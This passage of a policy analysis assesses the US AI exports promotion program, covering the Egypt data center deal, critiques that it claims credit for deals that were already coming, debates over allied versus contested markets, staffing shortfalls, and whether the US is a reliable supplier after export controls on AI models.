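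Neither total is limited to AI, and the two may overlap because a diplomat and a trade officer often work on the same contract. A client's verification is useful evidence that the deal exists and that officials helped, but it doesn't establish that the client would have lost without them. An aircraft maker with the best plane and a long-standing customer can truthfully confirm that officials helped with a sale it would have made anyway.

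### Egypt as evidence for official help

The best recent evidence for the fourth premise comes from Cairo. When the administration learned of Huawei's bid, the State Department contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival offer. Xi Jinping arrived on September 1 and agreed with Egypt's president to expand cooperation on AI. After Xi left, Egypt's communications minister met an American consortium of data center developers, and soon afterward Egypt announced a $1 billion data center built on Nvidia technology. This account comes from *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026), published by Alhurra, a broadcaster long funded by the US government.

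Without the State Department's involvement, American companies might not have bid. American data center developers had not historically treated Egypt as a market, while Huawei had been there for decades. U.S. government attention could plausibly change the result in countries like this.

It is still hard to say how much the diplomacy mattered. Lee does not report a decision by Egypt on the Huawei tender, so the Nvidia-based center may be a separate project. Egypt may have preferred Nvidia's chips because they are better. It has also needed American permission to import advanced chips since 2023, which gives Washington influence that trade fairs cannot.

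Designation didn't cause the Egyptian deal, since Egypt announced it about two months before Commerce named its first 33 packages. In late August, The Next Web reported that the export promotion program had produced no deals. That was hardly a fair test, because no packages were available yet. Still, the Egyptian deal is better evidence for American diplomacy in general than for this program.

### Credit for deals already coming

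Winter-Levy and Tawil published the fullest criticism of the program in Just Security in June 2026. They accepted that China could establish itself in contested markets and that the U.S. government should respond, but they expected the program to end up "mostly claiming credit for deals U.S. firms were going to close anyway."

Their main example is the first project that officials marketed as part of the program, an AI data center in South Korea. South Korea is a close ally with a sophisticated technology industry and existing American suppliers, so the companies probably needed little help. This is only one project, and Winter-Levy and Tawil don't show that it would have gone ahead without support. But the data center resembles the $900 million deal in the table more than it does the X-ray system.

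They blame the design of the call. Commerce named no priority countries and let companies choose their own markets, so companies choose places where they expect to make money. A lobbyist for technology companies made a similar complaint eight months earlier in Axios' *Trump's AI exports program stumbles out of the gate* (2025), saying the administration was leaving too much for industry to work out.

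Winter-Levy and Tawil recommend several changes:

- **Priority markets.** Commerce should publish a list of large, strategically important countries that might otherwise adopt Chinese technology, and explain its selection criteria in more detail.
- **A named obstacle.** Companies should identify what is blocking a deal and how the program's tools would remove it. Officials should then check the claim.
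- **More on-demand work.** Unless Commerce gives the pre-set route clearer direction, it should put on-demand deals first. Companies would usually find the buyers, and the government would start a deal itself only in rare cases.
- **Evidence of feasibility.** Officials should look for a serious buyer, a credible business plan and a supplier with a good record.

The second recommendation is probably the most useful. If a Kenyan hospital network wants the X-ray system but can't get a long-term loan, a guarantee from the Export-Import Bank could make the sale possible. But if the network has the money and prefers another product, a letter from the ambassador is unlikely to change its mind. Companies would have an incentive to exaggerate their obstacles, as the writers recognize, but officials can verify a missing loan or an unfair tender rule.

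Commerce has a partial answer. In the call, it favored markets where American engagement could sway a buyer, which is close to an additionality test. It also received about three times as many applications as it expected, so the vagueness evidently didn't deter companies. But the number of applications measures companies' interest in government help, and even a company that is nearly certain of a sale has good reason to apply.

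The remedies carry their own risk, because the deals that most need government help tend to have the weakest business case. Winter-Levy and Tawil warn that such projects can become white elephants. Banks may refuse to finance a hospital system because they are too cautious, or because the hospitals can't pay for the electricity. Commerce therefore needs deals that are sound with government help but doubtful without it, and there may not be many.

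Official backing can also reduce the chance of a sale. Winter-Levy and Tawil argue that a federally branded package is easy for local critics to attack, and that visible American involvement may be a liability in many countries. If designation lowered the chance of selling the X-ray system in France from 50 to 40 percent, expected sales would fall by $10 million. Commerce could limit this risk by letting a company use the financing or licensing help without the publicity.

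### Allies first, or contested markets first

CNAS had recommended a similar approach in December 2025. It proposed offering American AI everywhere but concentrating staff and money on "swing markets" where private companies may invest too little. It wanted public funds to go to strategically important exports that the private market wouldn't deliver, and it wanted projects to produce long-term value for the buyer. It also called for flexible rules on which American companies could take part and for benefits suited to each destination.

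The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argued for nearly the opposite priority in *American AI Exports Program* (2025). It recommended putting close allies and partners first, especially Israel, Ukraine, Japan and South Korea, because their companies can contribute military technology and their governments follow similar security rules. Under its proposal, Commerce would review how well a country screens hostile investment, how closely its export controls match American ones and how it protects university research before giving it priority.

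Malaysia would probably rank high on CNAS's list and low on the foundation's. The South Korean data center that Winter-Levy and Tawil criticize would fit the foundation's plan well. The foundation's case is strongest if the aim is to combine allied intelligence and weapons systems, because a shared technical base is useful for that even if the customer would have bought American technology anyway. The case is weaker if the aim is to keep Huawei out, because Huawei is less likely to win contracts in Japan than in Malaysia.

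The foundation also wanted stricter ownership rules than Commerce adopted. Companies would have to disclose their foreign owners, and Commerce could bar companies that adversaries might influence. The rules would apply to stakes of 10 percent or more, or 5 percent in sensitive fields such as health care and defense. The Seattle company with a 12 percent Chinese shareholder could join a consortium under the call, but the foundation's rules would cover it whatever it supplied.

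The administration hasn't clearly chosen between the two approaches. When the Department of Commerce announced the call in March, Under Secretary Kimmitt said American leadership depended on exporting AI "to allies around the world." Two weeks later, his agency told applicants that it favored markets where buyers were choosing between American and Chinese technology. Some countries are both allied and contested, but trade officers with limited time still need to know whether to put an ally like Japan ahead of a contested market like Malaysia.

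### Too few officials

The choice of markets matters more because the program has few staff abroad. At the July hearing, officials raised concerns about whether Commerce and the State Department had enough staff for their growing role in commercial diplomacy. The Foreign Commercial Service, which carries out the program abroad, has about 200 staff and is present at roughly a third of American diplomatic posts.

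Fogel told the hearing that those offices cover about 95 percent of the world economy. That is a fair reply if the goal is total exports, but it is less reassuring for contested markets. The posts without an office are probably mostly in small or poor countries, where American companies are least likely to go on their own. The same 200 people also have to help exporters of all other products.

Export licensing also lacks capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security had staff turnover of nearly 20 percent and processed about 25 percent fewer licenses, according to TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Reviews took months, and billions of dollars of exports were awaiting approval.

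A long queue makes priority treatment more valuable to a designated consortium, but serving the consortium first can delay other exporters. The consortium might win a sale because of its designation while an American rival outside the program loses one, and a count of the program's successes would leave out the rival's loss.

### Whether Washington is a reliable supplier

Everything the program offers depends on buyers' confidence that American technology will keep working. On June 12, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bureau cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the order as the first time the United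 States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. The government had reversed its decision on Fable 5 by July 1.

The security concern may have been legitimate, because a model that can attack banks or power grids is dangerous if its safeguards fail. But customers who had done nothing wrong lost a service overnight. The administration promotes American AI partly by warning that China could disrupt the systems China supplies, and in this case the US government disrupted a service for customers of American AI.

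Graylin and Rosenwasser cite competitors' reactions. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as available without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana promoted its own model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that none of this was a coincidence. That is plausible for the advertising but not for the models, because a competitive model takes more than a day to build. They also don't show that any customer left an American company because of the order.

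India is a clearer case of hedging. The Biden administration had put it in a restricted tier for advanced chips, and the Trump administration replaced the tiers with case-by-case decisions. Indian defense technology companies have responded by designing models for older or domestically made chips, according to a Just Security article on US-India cooperation. The article names none of these companies, and nationalist industrial policy would push them in the same direction anyway. Indian companies also have little wish to use Chinese models or hardware, so hedging does not mean a turn to China.

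India also continues to work with Washington. It has joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, and in February it signed an AI partnership with the United States, according to ORF America's *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation*. But India may still want software that would keep working if American policy changed. American exporters would then probably supply a smaller share of each Indian system rather than lose whole contracts.

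Export controls can also help American sellers. The U.S. government warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend 910C anywhere could violate American rules, and some Trump officials believed the warning was why Malaysia backed away from its first Huawei project. By September 2026, Malaysia was considering the same chip again. It was also discussing a new tender in which Nvidia could compete more directly, so American pressure may yet lead to a sale.

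The November chip rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security complicates that sale. Telekom Malaysia would have to wait for an American license to buy Nvidia chips, while an American cloud company in the same city would not. The bureau has a real smuggling problem, but the rule gives Anwar's government another reason to doubt that it could control a system built on American chips.

The administration's best reply is that other countries keep buying American technology. Egypt announced its Nvidia-based data center about three months after the order to Anthropic, and Qatar agreed to its chip deal about a week after the new rule came out. Chinese suppliers are subject to political control too, and Huawei can't yet deliver comparable chips in large numbers. For now, many governments will probably accept the risk of depending on Washington because American products are better. But this protects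 American sales only as long as the products stay better, and a government that buys Nvidia chips today can still spend the next five years preparing to replace them.
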